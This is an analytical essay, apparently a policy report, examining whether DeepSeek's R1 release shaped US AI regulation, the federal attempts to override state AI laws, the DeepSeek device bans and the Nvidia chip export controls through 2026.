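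On 21 January Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and military software, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. In it he told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan, according to Transformer. R1 had been released the day before, and Nvidia's shares had not yet fallen. Wang had been making the same case to Congress for years.

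People who wanted light regulation of AI sometimes contradicted each other about China. In one of the hearings Leach studied, Rijul Gupta, who ran DeepMedia AI, warned senators not to adopt China's rules because a state-driven approach would harm the public, which implied that strict regulation was China's approach. But when David Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's order in January 2025, he complained that Biden had restricted American companies without asking whether China would do the same. The next day, Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies.

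### What people said after R1

Trump called R1 a "wake-up call for our industries" on the evening of 27 January, in a speech to House Republicans in Miami. He was less alarmed than the phrase suggests. AI takes up less than one page of the 20-page White House transcript, and Trump used the word "positive" four times about DeepSeek's cheaper method. He expected American companies to copy it and get the same result for less money. He also said nobody really knew whether the reports were true.

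Other Republicans sounded more hostile than Trump. House Speaker Mike Johnson attacked China over AI the same day, according to Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025). When a reporter asked Trump whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he said no and called it "a very good development". The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, quoted the exchange and wondered whether Trump might curb Congress's habit of putting security before competition.

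At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). Abiri treats the speech as an example of the Regulation Sacrifice because Vance also warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI for surveillance and propaganda, and told European governments not to work with them.

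Vance argued that restrictions would protect established companies from new ones, a case that hardly depended on China. His examples of bad rules were the European Union's laws on online content and data protection. The United States then refused to sign the summit's final statement, which called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical and safe. Vance already had firm views on regulation. Six months before R1's release, Fortune (2024) reported that his ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted less regulation had influenced him.

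OpenAI made the most thorough attempt to turn R1 into policy. In February the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and by 15 March it had received 8,755 comments (Mintz, 2025), including some from companies, universities, publishers and civil society groups (Just Security). In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, called R1 noteworthy "as a gauge of the state of this competition". He thought R1's reasoning was at best on a par with several American models, but concluded that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He also called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled without giving evidence for either claim.

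Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and notes that OpenAI invoked China in every proposal.

| What OpenAI asked for | Why China made it necessary |
|---|---|
| Protection from state AI laws | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers probably have the same works already and are unlikely to respect the owners' rights |
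| Help with building data centres and power supply | An authoritarian state can marshal resources quickly |
| Faster use of AI in government | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and armed forces |
| Export rules that spread American AI | China may press poorer countries to adopt its systems |

OpenAI had these ideas before R1's release. Lehane wrote that the proposals came from the company's *Economic Blueprint*, except for the one on copyright, which updated it. OpenAI had published the first version of the blueprint on 13 January, a week before R1 came out. He gave SB 1047 as an example of the state rules he wanted to override, although California's governor had vetoed it the previous September.

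Other companies used the same argument to support different requests. Abiri reports that Google also wanted the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic endorsed the aim of American dominance but asked the government to develop "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system". If China is catching up, a government may have more reason to inspect the strongest models.

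On 8 May the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to examine how removing regulatory barriers could secure American dominance, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulations. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted the United States to win, but the committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership* shows that she focused mostly on getting other countries to adopt American technology.

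The witnesses, Altman and executives from Microsoft, AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave, urged a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, observes that this was a notable shift for Altman. Two years earlier he had told senators that a new agency should license powerful models. Dawn's *AI giants give Congress policy wishlist for beating China* (2025) reports that the industry had "seized on" DeepSeek to lobby for more favourable policies. R1 can explain only part of Altman's change of mind, though, because OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 in August 2024.

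By July the administration had officially made the race the starting point for its AI policy. According to Transformer, the first line of its Action Plan says that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI".

Officials and executives probably talked about the race more in 2025 than before, but this is hard to establish. Transformer's count covers one document, and Leach looked for themes in hearings that ended before R1, so neither measures how often they talked about it both before and after January 2025. In February, Povolny had the impression that the discussion had moved from responsible oversight to excuses for abandoning safeguards. That is one observer's view from a month after the release, though the May hearing is consistent with it.

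The public seems to have been less persuaded by the argument. In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and 80% said yes. A single survey cannot show whether R1 changed anyone's mind, but it helps explain why state politicians kept proposing such rules while federal officials talked about dominance.

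### Biden's order and the order that replaced it

Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models and computing clusters, and told agencies to promote competition and attract foreign experts. Trump promised at a rally in Iowa that December to cancel it "on Day One", according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party put the promise in its July 2024 platform, saying the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

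Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, as he had promised. In the revoking order, the White House cited diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" as reasons, and did not mention China. In the Miami speech a week later, Trump said he had ended Biden's AI rules so that companies could concentrate on being the best and not on being "woke". Moments later he turned to DeepSeek but did not connect the two subjects, although Sacks did so the same day.

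Sacks's claim that the order had "hamstrung" American AI companies was also weak on its merits. OpenAI released o1 and announced o3 while the order was in force, and R1 only caught up with o1. American companies might have moved faster without the order, but Sacks offered no evidence that any of them had delayed a model because of it.

The order of 23 January required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "dominance". It also gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, according to the text in the Federal Register. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) describes the order as fulfilling Trump's promise and compares it to his 2019 order on American AI leadership. Neither the fact sheet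 nor the 23 January order names a rival country, though Abiri thinks Trump was explicitly linking deregulation to outpacing China.

The order's practical effect was modest at first. Eric Gastfriend, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that it was a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. He added that agencies had stopped work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump revoked the earlier order that Monday.

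### The AI Action Plan

R1 had a better chance of influencing the Action Plan because officials wrote nearly all of it after the crash. Mintz had raised doubts about the hands-off approach in January, but they were short-lived, because Vance told his Paris audience on 11 February that the plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

The published plan called for removing regulatory barriers, approving data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially for the Department of Defense. Most of this matches what Trump and his advisers had said before they took office. Several of those advisers came from technology investment, and Transformer argues that companies close to the White House heavily shaped the administration's priorities.

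R1 also did not speed up the AI Action Plan. In January, Trump had set a 180-day deadline, which fell on 22 July, and the White House published the plan the next day. The revised memoranda on government use of AI came out in April, more than a week after their deadline. The administration might have moved faster if it had thought China had overtaken the United States.

Two details of the plan look more like responses to DeepSeek. The plan encouraged American developers to release open-weight models, on the grounds that they could become global standards. It also directed CAISI, the government's testing centre, to check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's positions. Few Americans had used a Chinese chatbot before January 2025, so there had been little demand for such tests. The support for open-weight models is less clearly due to R1, because in July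 2024, under Biden, the Commerce Department had already advised against restricting them.

Cruz followed the plan with his own bill, the SANDBOX Act, at a hearing that September. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, the bill was meant to let companies try new uses of AI where outdated federal regulations hinder them.

### The attempts to override state laws

Congress has never passed a general AI law, so the states have written most of the rules that American developers object to. By Lehane's count, state legislators introduced 781 AI bills in the first ten weeks of 2025. Companies that sell the same model everywhere would dislike having to follow many different laws even without competition from China. Thierer proposed a moratorium on new AI regulation in May 2024, eight months before R1's release, and later told Congress how much R1 had frightened him.

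On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's large tax and spending bill by one vote. A few paragraphs of the bill would have banned state AI regulation for ten years. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China, and Abiri calls it the high point of the Regulation Sacrifice. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the race argument persuaded members.

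The Senate removed the ban on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed it. Most of them were worried about losing the power to protect children, consumers and artists, and they could oppose the ban without disputing anything Cruz said about China. Some senators who had supported a weaker version voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to fail, so the margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was.

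Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. He justified the order partly by saying that the US was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI.

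An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Lehane had admitted in a March 2025 footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for one.

The companies meanwhile prepared for the November 2026 elections. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, that raised over $100 million, Transformer reports. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta paid for two other funds, one focused on California. The American Edge Project, a separate group which received money from Meta, had already run advertisements about the AI race with China on Facebook and television.

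### State laws that passed anyway

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, just over a week after Trump's order against state AI laws.

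These laws are evidence against the view that the shock of R1 intensified the race with China enough to sweep away safety rules. If it had, SB 53 should have been less likely than SB 1047 to become law, yet only SB 53 did. California is home to most of the leading American developers, so its politicians had the most to lose if such rules did hand the lead to China, and they had heard that argument at length in 2024.

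SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, requires less of developers than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue over severe harm. A simpler explanation for Wiener's weaker bill than fear of China is that the stronger one had failed four months before R1, and Newsom had then appointed a group of experts whose advice favored disclosure.

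### The safety institute loses the word "safety"

Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test advanced models. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, which was close to what Vance had said in Paris. Britain, which had much less hope of winning an AI race, had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, so the word "safety" was losing favour there too.

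The renamed centre still tested American models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and look for hidden back doors in them. Lehane had already proposed in March "reimagining" the institute as a single "front door" for AI companies that would also evaluate foreign models "for the potential for back doors or malign influence". CAISI's first public study of a foreign developer, released that September, was about DeepSeek.

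### Bans on DeepSeek

The quickest official reaction to R1 was to ban its use. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices on 31 January 2025, four days after the crash. New York did the same on 10 February and Virginia a day later. The Navy and NASA told their staff not to use it, and parts of the Commerce Department followed in March. Officials mostly cited privacy and security, because the app sent users' data to China, where the government can demand access to it.

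Many states had banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from official devices since 2022, and Congress did the same for federal devices in December of that year. With these rules to copy, governments could easily write and defend bans on DeepSeek. DeepSeek had offered a chatbot for more than a year, but American governments acted only when large numbers of people began to download it.

Banning the app from official phones also did not stop American companies from downloading R1's weights and running the model on their own computers, which they could do without sending any data to China. Microsoft was already selling access to R1 hosted on its own computers by the end of January.

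The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, proposed by Senator Josh Hawley, would have banned importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, research with Chinese institutions, and investment in certain Chinese AI companies. The Internet Governance Project warned that the bill would threaten the open-source software that AI systems depend on. Congress did not take up the bill in 2025. In February, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed a much narrower measure that would ban DeepSeek from all federal devices.

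Trump said that DeepSeek was no threat to national security, but agencies and states went ahead with their bans. Neither his relaxed comments nor Sacks's alarmed ones were a good guide to policy.

### How Beijing responded

Chinese leaders celebrated DeepSeek but did not change their policies much. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January, the day R1 came out, so officials had evidently noticed him before the release. On 17 February he joined the heads of much larger companies at a meeting with President Xi Jinping.

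In April Xi told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that AI was a strategic technology and that China had to master advanced chips and basic software. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Abiri, who quotes the speech, believes Chinese leaders see AI as a contest for national survival. But he also quotes Xi telling the Politburo in 2018, more than six years before R1, to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. Abiri admits that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and changes to its rules, because the government does not reveal its internal debates.

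China's main AI policy since R1 is the AI+ Initiative, which the government published in August 2025. Li had introduced the slogan in March 2024, ten months before R1. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry and public services to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and it does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, according to Transformer. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore.

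Several specialists on China doubt that Beijing is in the race Americans describe. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals within about five years. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state effort to build general AI would require. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks a strategy of wide adoption suits a country with strong industry and few advanced chips. China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. JD Vance also compared AI to the steam engine, and concluded that Washington should cut red tape (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*).

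Liang and the heads of Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build general AI, but Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion in total, including its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese term for general AI can also mean something closer to "general-purpose AI", so Chinese officials who use it may mean a less dramatic technology. A secret programme to build general AI would not appear in published plans, but it would need a great many chips, which are hard to hide.

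American rhetoric may still have affected Chinese policy. When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is a single anecdote, but it fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear that talk of a race could start one. Even so, in the spring of 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States.

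### A verdict on each rule

| Decision | Date | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's AI order | 20 January 2025 | Justified | Trump had promised it since December 2023, and Sacks cited R1 afterwards |
| Order on removing barriers to AI | 23 January 2025 | Unaffected | It carried out the same promise before the public had noticed R1 |
| Bans on DeepSeek on official devices | From January 2025 | Initiated | Governments acted within days of the app's success |
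| House ban on state AI laws | 22 May 2025, removed 1 July | Justified | Supporters had the idea in 2024 and later added R1 to their case |
| Renaming of the AI Safety Institute | 3 June 2025 | Unaffected | It fits the administration's general dislike of AI safety policy |
| Government tests of Chinese models | June and July 2025 | Initiated | CAISI received the task after R1 and began with DeepSeek |
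| AI Action Plan as a whole | 23 July 2025 | Justified | It kept to its schedule and to the direction Trump had already chosen |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | September and December 2025 | Unaffected | Both passed in spite of the race argument |
| Order against state AI laws | 11 December 2025 | Justified | It revived a plan that Congress had rejected |

The verdict on the ban on state AI laws is the least certain. R1 may have helped Cruz and his allies win some votes in private, which would make "hastened" a fairer verdict, but the large number of state bills explains the timing at least as well. The two verdicts of "initiated" are more certain, and both of those decisions made officials more careful, though only about Chinese products. R1 did not visibly start or speed up any decision that freed American developers from a rule.

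## Export controls on AI chips

Some people cited R1 to argue for tighter American export controls on AI chips, and others to argue for looser ones. The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and approved sales of the much more powerful H200 in December. In November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. R1 probably hastened the April 2025 restriction, but trade talks, lobbying and smuggling better explain the later decisions.

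### The chips DeepSeek had

Nvidia designed the H800 to stay just inside the American limits of October 2022, and the H20 to stay inside those of October 2023.

| Nvidia chip | Sale to China |
|---|---|
| H100 | Illegal without a licence since its release |
| H800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Legal until April 2025, with licences promised again from July 2025 |
| H200 | Licences almost always refused until January 2026, then decided case by case |

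The H20 computes slowly but exchanges data quickly with memory and other chips (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). That makes it well suited to inference, or running a finished model. Reasoning models such as R1 need a lot of inference, so R1's release made the H20 more valuable.

The 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used for V3 were probably a small part of its stock. Amodei cited a report of 50,000 chips, which came from the research firm SemiAnalysis and described a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. He writes that any H100s must have been smuggled, but that DeepSeek probably bought the H800s before the ban and that the H20s were still legal. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. The bipartisan House Select Committee on China disagreed in April 2025. Its *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm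 DeepSeek* (2025) mentions reports of more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, some of which DeepSeek may have obtained by getting around the rules.

Since 2022, the United States has also restricted the use of chips in large Chinese supercomputers, so a company can violate the rules even with chips it bought legally. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank quoted by Nellis and Freifeld, thought the machine that trained V3 probably violated them.

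The committee also said that H20s were important in creating R1, but DeepSeek's figures list only H800 hours for training V3 and R1. DeepSeek may have used H20s for experiments or to serve its users, but R1 is weak evidence that the H20 is good for training.

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary about records he had obtained from Nvidia. According to the letter, Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s by adapting its algorithms and software to the hardware (House Select Committee on China, 2026). DeepSeek was not on any blacklist at the time, so Nvidia treated it as an ordinary customer.

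### The argument for tighter controls

Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that R1 made export controls more important. He reasoned that when training becomes more efficient, AI companies spend as much as before, or more, to build a better model, because a more intelligent model is worth so much to them. DeepSeek's methods would help both American and Chinese companies build stronger models, and the company with the most chips would still have an advantage.

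Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips, which he was certain American companies would have. If Chinese companies had them too, he argued, both countries would have extremely powerful AI, and China might take the lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If Chinese companies did not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. They might turn that lead into a lasting one, because AI can help to build better AI. Amodei thought that only well-enforced controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

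In Amodei's view, a few smuggled chips do not mean the controls have failed. He estimates that DeepSeek's whole stock of chips cost $1 billion, and he thinks a country can hide purchases of that size but not $100 billion. At the same price of $20,000 per chip, a million chips would cost $20 billion.

But Amodei's own figures imply that the controls would only delay China. Suppose a model takes a million chips to train in 2027. If the cost of a given level of ability falls by three quarters each year, as he guesses, the same model would need 250,000 chips in 2028 and about 62,000 in 2029, close to the number DeepSeek reportedly has. The delay would be somewhat longer than two years because part of the saving comes from better chips, which the controls withhold. At the slower rate his team published in 2020, the delay would be almost six years. Amodei could reply that two years is enough if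 AI is by then speeding up its own development.

A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* on LessWrong raised a different objection, that China and several other countries would be able to steal the first such models almost immediately, so the United States would not be alone for long. The reader conceded that a thief might lack the chips to run a stolen model on a large scale, which is a reason to restrict chips used for inference.

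The House committee also wanted tighter controls, but for a different reason. On 29 January 2025, two days after the crash, Moolenaar and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Trump's national security adviser, rejecting the idea that R1 had discredited the controls (House Select Committee on China, 2025). Liang had called the embargo on advanced chips a serious obstacle, and the H800 had been available only because officials were slow to update the limits. The two lawmakers asked the administration to control the H20 and other inference chips, and to consider strict licensing for countries such as Singapore, which accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter although most of the chips ended up elsewhere.

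Amodei and the committee disagreed about how much the controls had hurt DeepSeek. Amodei thought it had not been much shorter of chips than American developers, and that its efficiency came more from talent than from scarcity. If he was right, the controls had hardly begun to work by 2024. Liang was in a better position to know, but he had a reason to complain about the embargo.

### The argument for looser controls

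Nvidia was already opposing tighter controls before R1's release. A week earlier, it had attacked Biden's diffusion rule on the day the rule came out (Fortune, 2025). According to Bloomberg's *Trump officials discuss tighter curbs on Nvidia's China sales*, its main argument is that restrictions weaken American companies and make China more determined to do without American technology. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, was still making this case in April 2026. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

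Some of Trump's officials came to agree. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*. He called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could make itself. Bessent feared that other countries would also start buying Chinese chips.

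R1 gave opponents of the controls, whom Doshi called "hypers", a second argument, that the policy had already failed. But DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024 on chips that were legal to export to China until October 2023, so the model can't have shown that Chinese companies could manage without such chips. At most, R1 showed that the first limits had been too loose.

The claim about self-reliance is stronger, because China was building up its own chip industry, but it kept doing so when the United States allowed sales. In late 2025, with the H20 legal again, Beijing warned Chinese companies against buying it, according to Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that days after Trump approved the H200 that December, Sacks said China was "rejecting" that chip as well. Because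 Beijing turns down chips to avoid dependence, allowing sales is unlikely to make China addicted to them.

Officials' case for the sales also relied on two claims that were hard to reconcile. The first was that selling Nvidia's chips did little harm because Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, already had equivalent ones. The second was that Chinese developers would come to rely on Nvidia's chips, which is more likely if those chips are better than Huawei's. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, thought Nvidia's H20 was better than many and perhaps most Chinese chips, and that China could not make enough of its own.

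### How long controls take to work

Chips last for years, so a company that loses its supplier can keep training models on the chips it has. Its models also keep improving because its researchers find more efficient methods.

In this illustration, an American company has 100,000 chips and a Chinese company has 50,000 when a ban begins. The American company doubles its stock every year, while the Chinese company gets no more chips. Every year, better methods also double what both companies can do with each chip. The table shows computing power in thousands of chips at first-year efficiency.

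| Years after the ban | American company | Chinese company | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 times |
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 4 times |
| 2 | 1,600 | 200 | 8 times |

After two years the Chinese company is much further behind, even though its effective computing power has quadrupled. Someone who looks only at its newest model might wrongly conclude that the ban had failed. Amodei expected the real gap to grow in this way with the next generation of data centres.

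Warnings of a ban lengthen the delay before it affects Chinese companies. These companies bought $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025 because they expected controls, according to a report in The Information cited in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025). That is 16 times the estimated cost of everything DeepSeek owned. Nvidia must not yet have filled some of these orders, since $16 billion is more than a third of its revenue for the quarter ending in April. Even so, three months of public discussion gave Chinese companies time to reduce the ban's impact.

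In 2026, Moonshot turned away new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3, which suggested that Chinese developers were short of chips. Export controls may not have been the only cause, since Amazon was also short of capacity even though it was free to buy any chip it wanted.

### Restricting the H20, January to April 2025

Trump ordered a review of export controls on 20 January 2025, the day of R1's release. Within ten days his officials were discussing restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Bloomberg reported that the talks were at a very early stage and that a decision was probably a long way off, because the administration had hardly begun to hire staff. Biden's staff had recommended restricting the chip, but his administration left office without doing so. Reuters' *Trump officials discussing tightening curbs on Nvidia's China sales, sources say* quoted Lennart Heim of the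 research institute RAND as saying that the topic "has been discussed for more than half a year" and that DeepSeek "highlights it".

R1 increased the pressure from Congress. In February, after the House committee's letter, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican Senator Josh Hawley jointly called for controls on the H20. Bloomberg reported later that month that some officials still wanted to restrict more of Nvidia's chips (Fortune, 2025).

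In April, Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat cost $1 million. On 9 April, Feng and Allyn reported that after the dinner the White House had put the H20 restrictions on hold, following a promise by Nvidia to invest in American data centres. Their sources said officials had worked on the restrictions for months and could have imposed them that week. But according to Nvidia, the government told it the same day that the H20 would need a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, so any pause won by lobbying was very short.

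The government cited the risk that China would use the chips in a supercomputer. It did not mention DeepSeek, though Nellis and Freifeld report that demand for DeepSeek's models had led Chinese companies to order more H20s. The House committee's report on DeepSeek, published on 16 April, came too late to have influenced the decision. It recommended wider controls and better enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*.

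The trade war is the main alternative explanation for the H20 restriction. Trump was raising tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% that month, and people in the chip industry expected the dispute to include the H20. The change of president also matters, since Lutnick had promised at his confirmation hearing to be "very strong" on chip controls. Still, Biden's officials had not acted on the idea of restricting the H20, and it became policy in under three months after members of both parties cited R1 to demand it. The cautious conclusion that R1 hastened the restriction seems best.

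### The end of the diffusion rule and the return of the H20

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Industry and allied governments had objected to Biden's limits on how many chips each country could buy. R1 could have been an argument for keeping the rule, since the rule was meant partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Singapore had arrested three people that winter for breaking American export controls, according to FDD (2025). BIS issued guidance on preventing such diversion but did not replace the rule's licensing system.

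The government reversed course on the H20 in July. On 14 July, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. The next day Bessent called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip" that the United States had used in trade talks in Geneva in May and London in June. Lutnick linked the reversal to China's agreement to resume exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he said, according to a Reuters report carried by The Sun.

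Bessent's account had changed. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) notes that in June he had told Congress the trade agreement was not a "quid pro quo" and had cited the H20 controls as proof that the administration was being tough. He may have decided only later that lifting them would be a useful concession, so the change does not show that officials imposed them in April to trade them away.

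Arguments based on R1 had helped to get the H20 restricted in April, but trade and lobbying together explain well enough why the restriction was lifted in July. Dominic Chiu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said in a Bloomberg article carried by TechCentral that Trump was "not ideologically fixated" on controls and would use them to get concessions. Moolenaar cited DeepSeek again when he objected, calling the H20 important to the company's rise. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) adds that the chip was well ahead of anything Chinese firms were mass-producing.

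Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had now succeeded. He added that allies would wonder why they should restrict their own exports if Washington might trade its controls away.

### Approving the H200

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. The H200 was Nvidia's second-best kind of chip, and the Institute for Progress estimated that it was almost six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

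Officials described the decision as a compromise between selling China everything and selling it nothing. They thought selling nothing would help Huawei. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. On the same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) put the H200 at least a generation ahead of China's best technology. Both claims can be true, because a company can match a system of good chips by linking a larger number of weaker ones. But China would need to make those extra chips, so access to the H200 was still valuable.

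Huang had also lobbied for the sales for months, and Trump had met Xi that autumn. Officials did not cite DeepSeek among their reasons. Both sides had cited R1 in January 2025, but by the end of the year most of those still citing it supported tighter controls, while officials who wanted looser controls talked about Huawei.

The formal rule took effect on 15 January 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Nvidia had to meet several conditions before officials would consider a licence:

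- Exports could not delay any American customer's order.
- China could receive at most half as many of the chips as American customers had.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers, so that the Chinese armed forces, for example, could not use the chips remotely.

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Two weeks later Moolenaar cited DeepSeek to argue for enforcing the conditions strictly, even if that stopped the sales altogether. He wrote that Nvidia had regarded DeepSeek as a civilian company, but that the Chinese armed forces were now using its models, so Nvidia could not honestly certify that its chips would never serve a military purpose. However, DeepSeek's models are free to download, so an army can use them whether or not DeepSeek has any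 H200s.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

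### The decision not to blacklist DeepSeek

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that American suppliers may not sell to without a licence, which is usually hard to get. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, a step that normally comes just before a listing. By June 2026 the administration had still not listed them because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

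DeepSeek was probably on the committee's list because of R1. A senior State Department official said the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations, but few people in Washington would have looked into a small Hangzhou laboratory if its app had not become so popular. R1 does not explain the delay, which also covered more than 100 companies unconnected to the model.

A listing would have made it harder for DeepSeek to buy American chips legally but would not have stopped Americans from using its models. It would also have done little about chips that DeepSeek rented abroad or bought through intermediaries.

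### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may still be able to rent one in Malaysia or Singapore and use it over the internet. BIS moved to restrict this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

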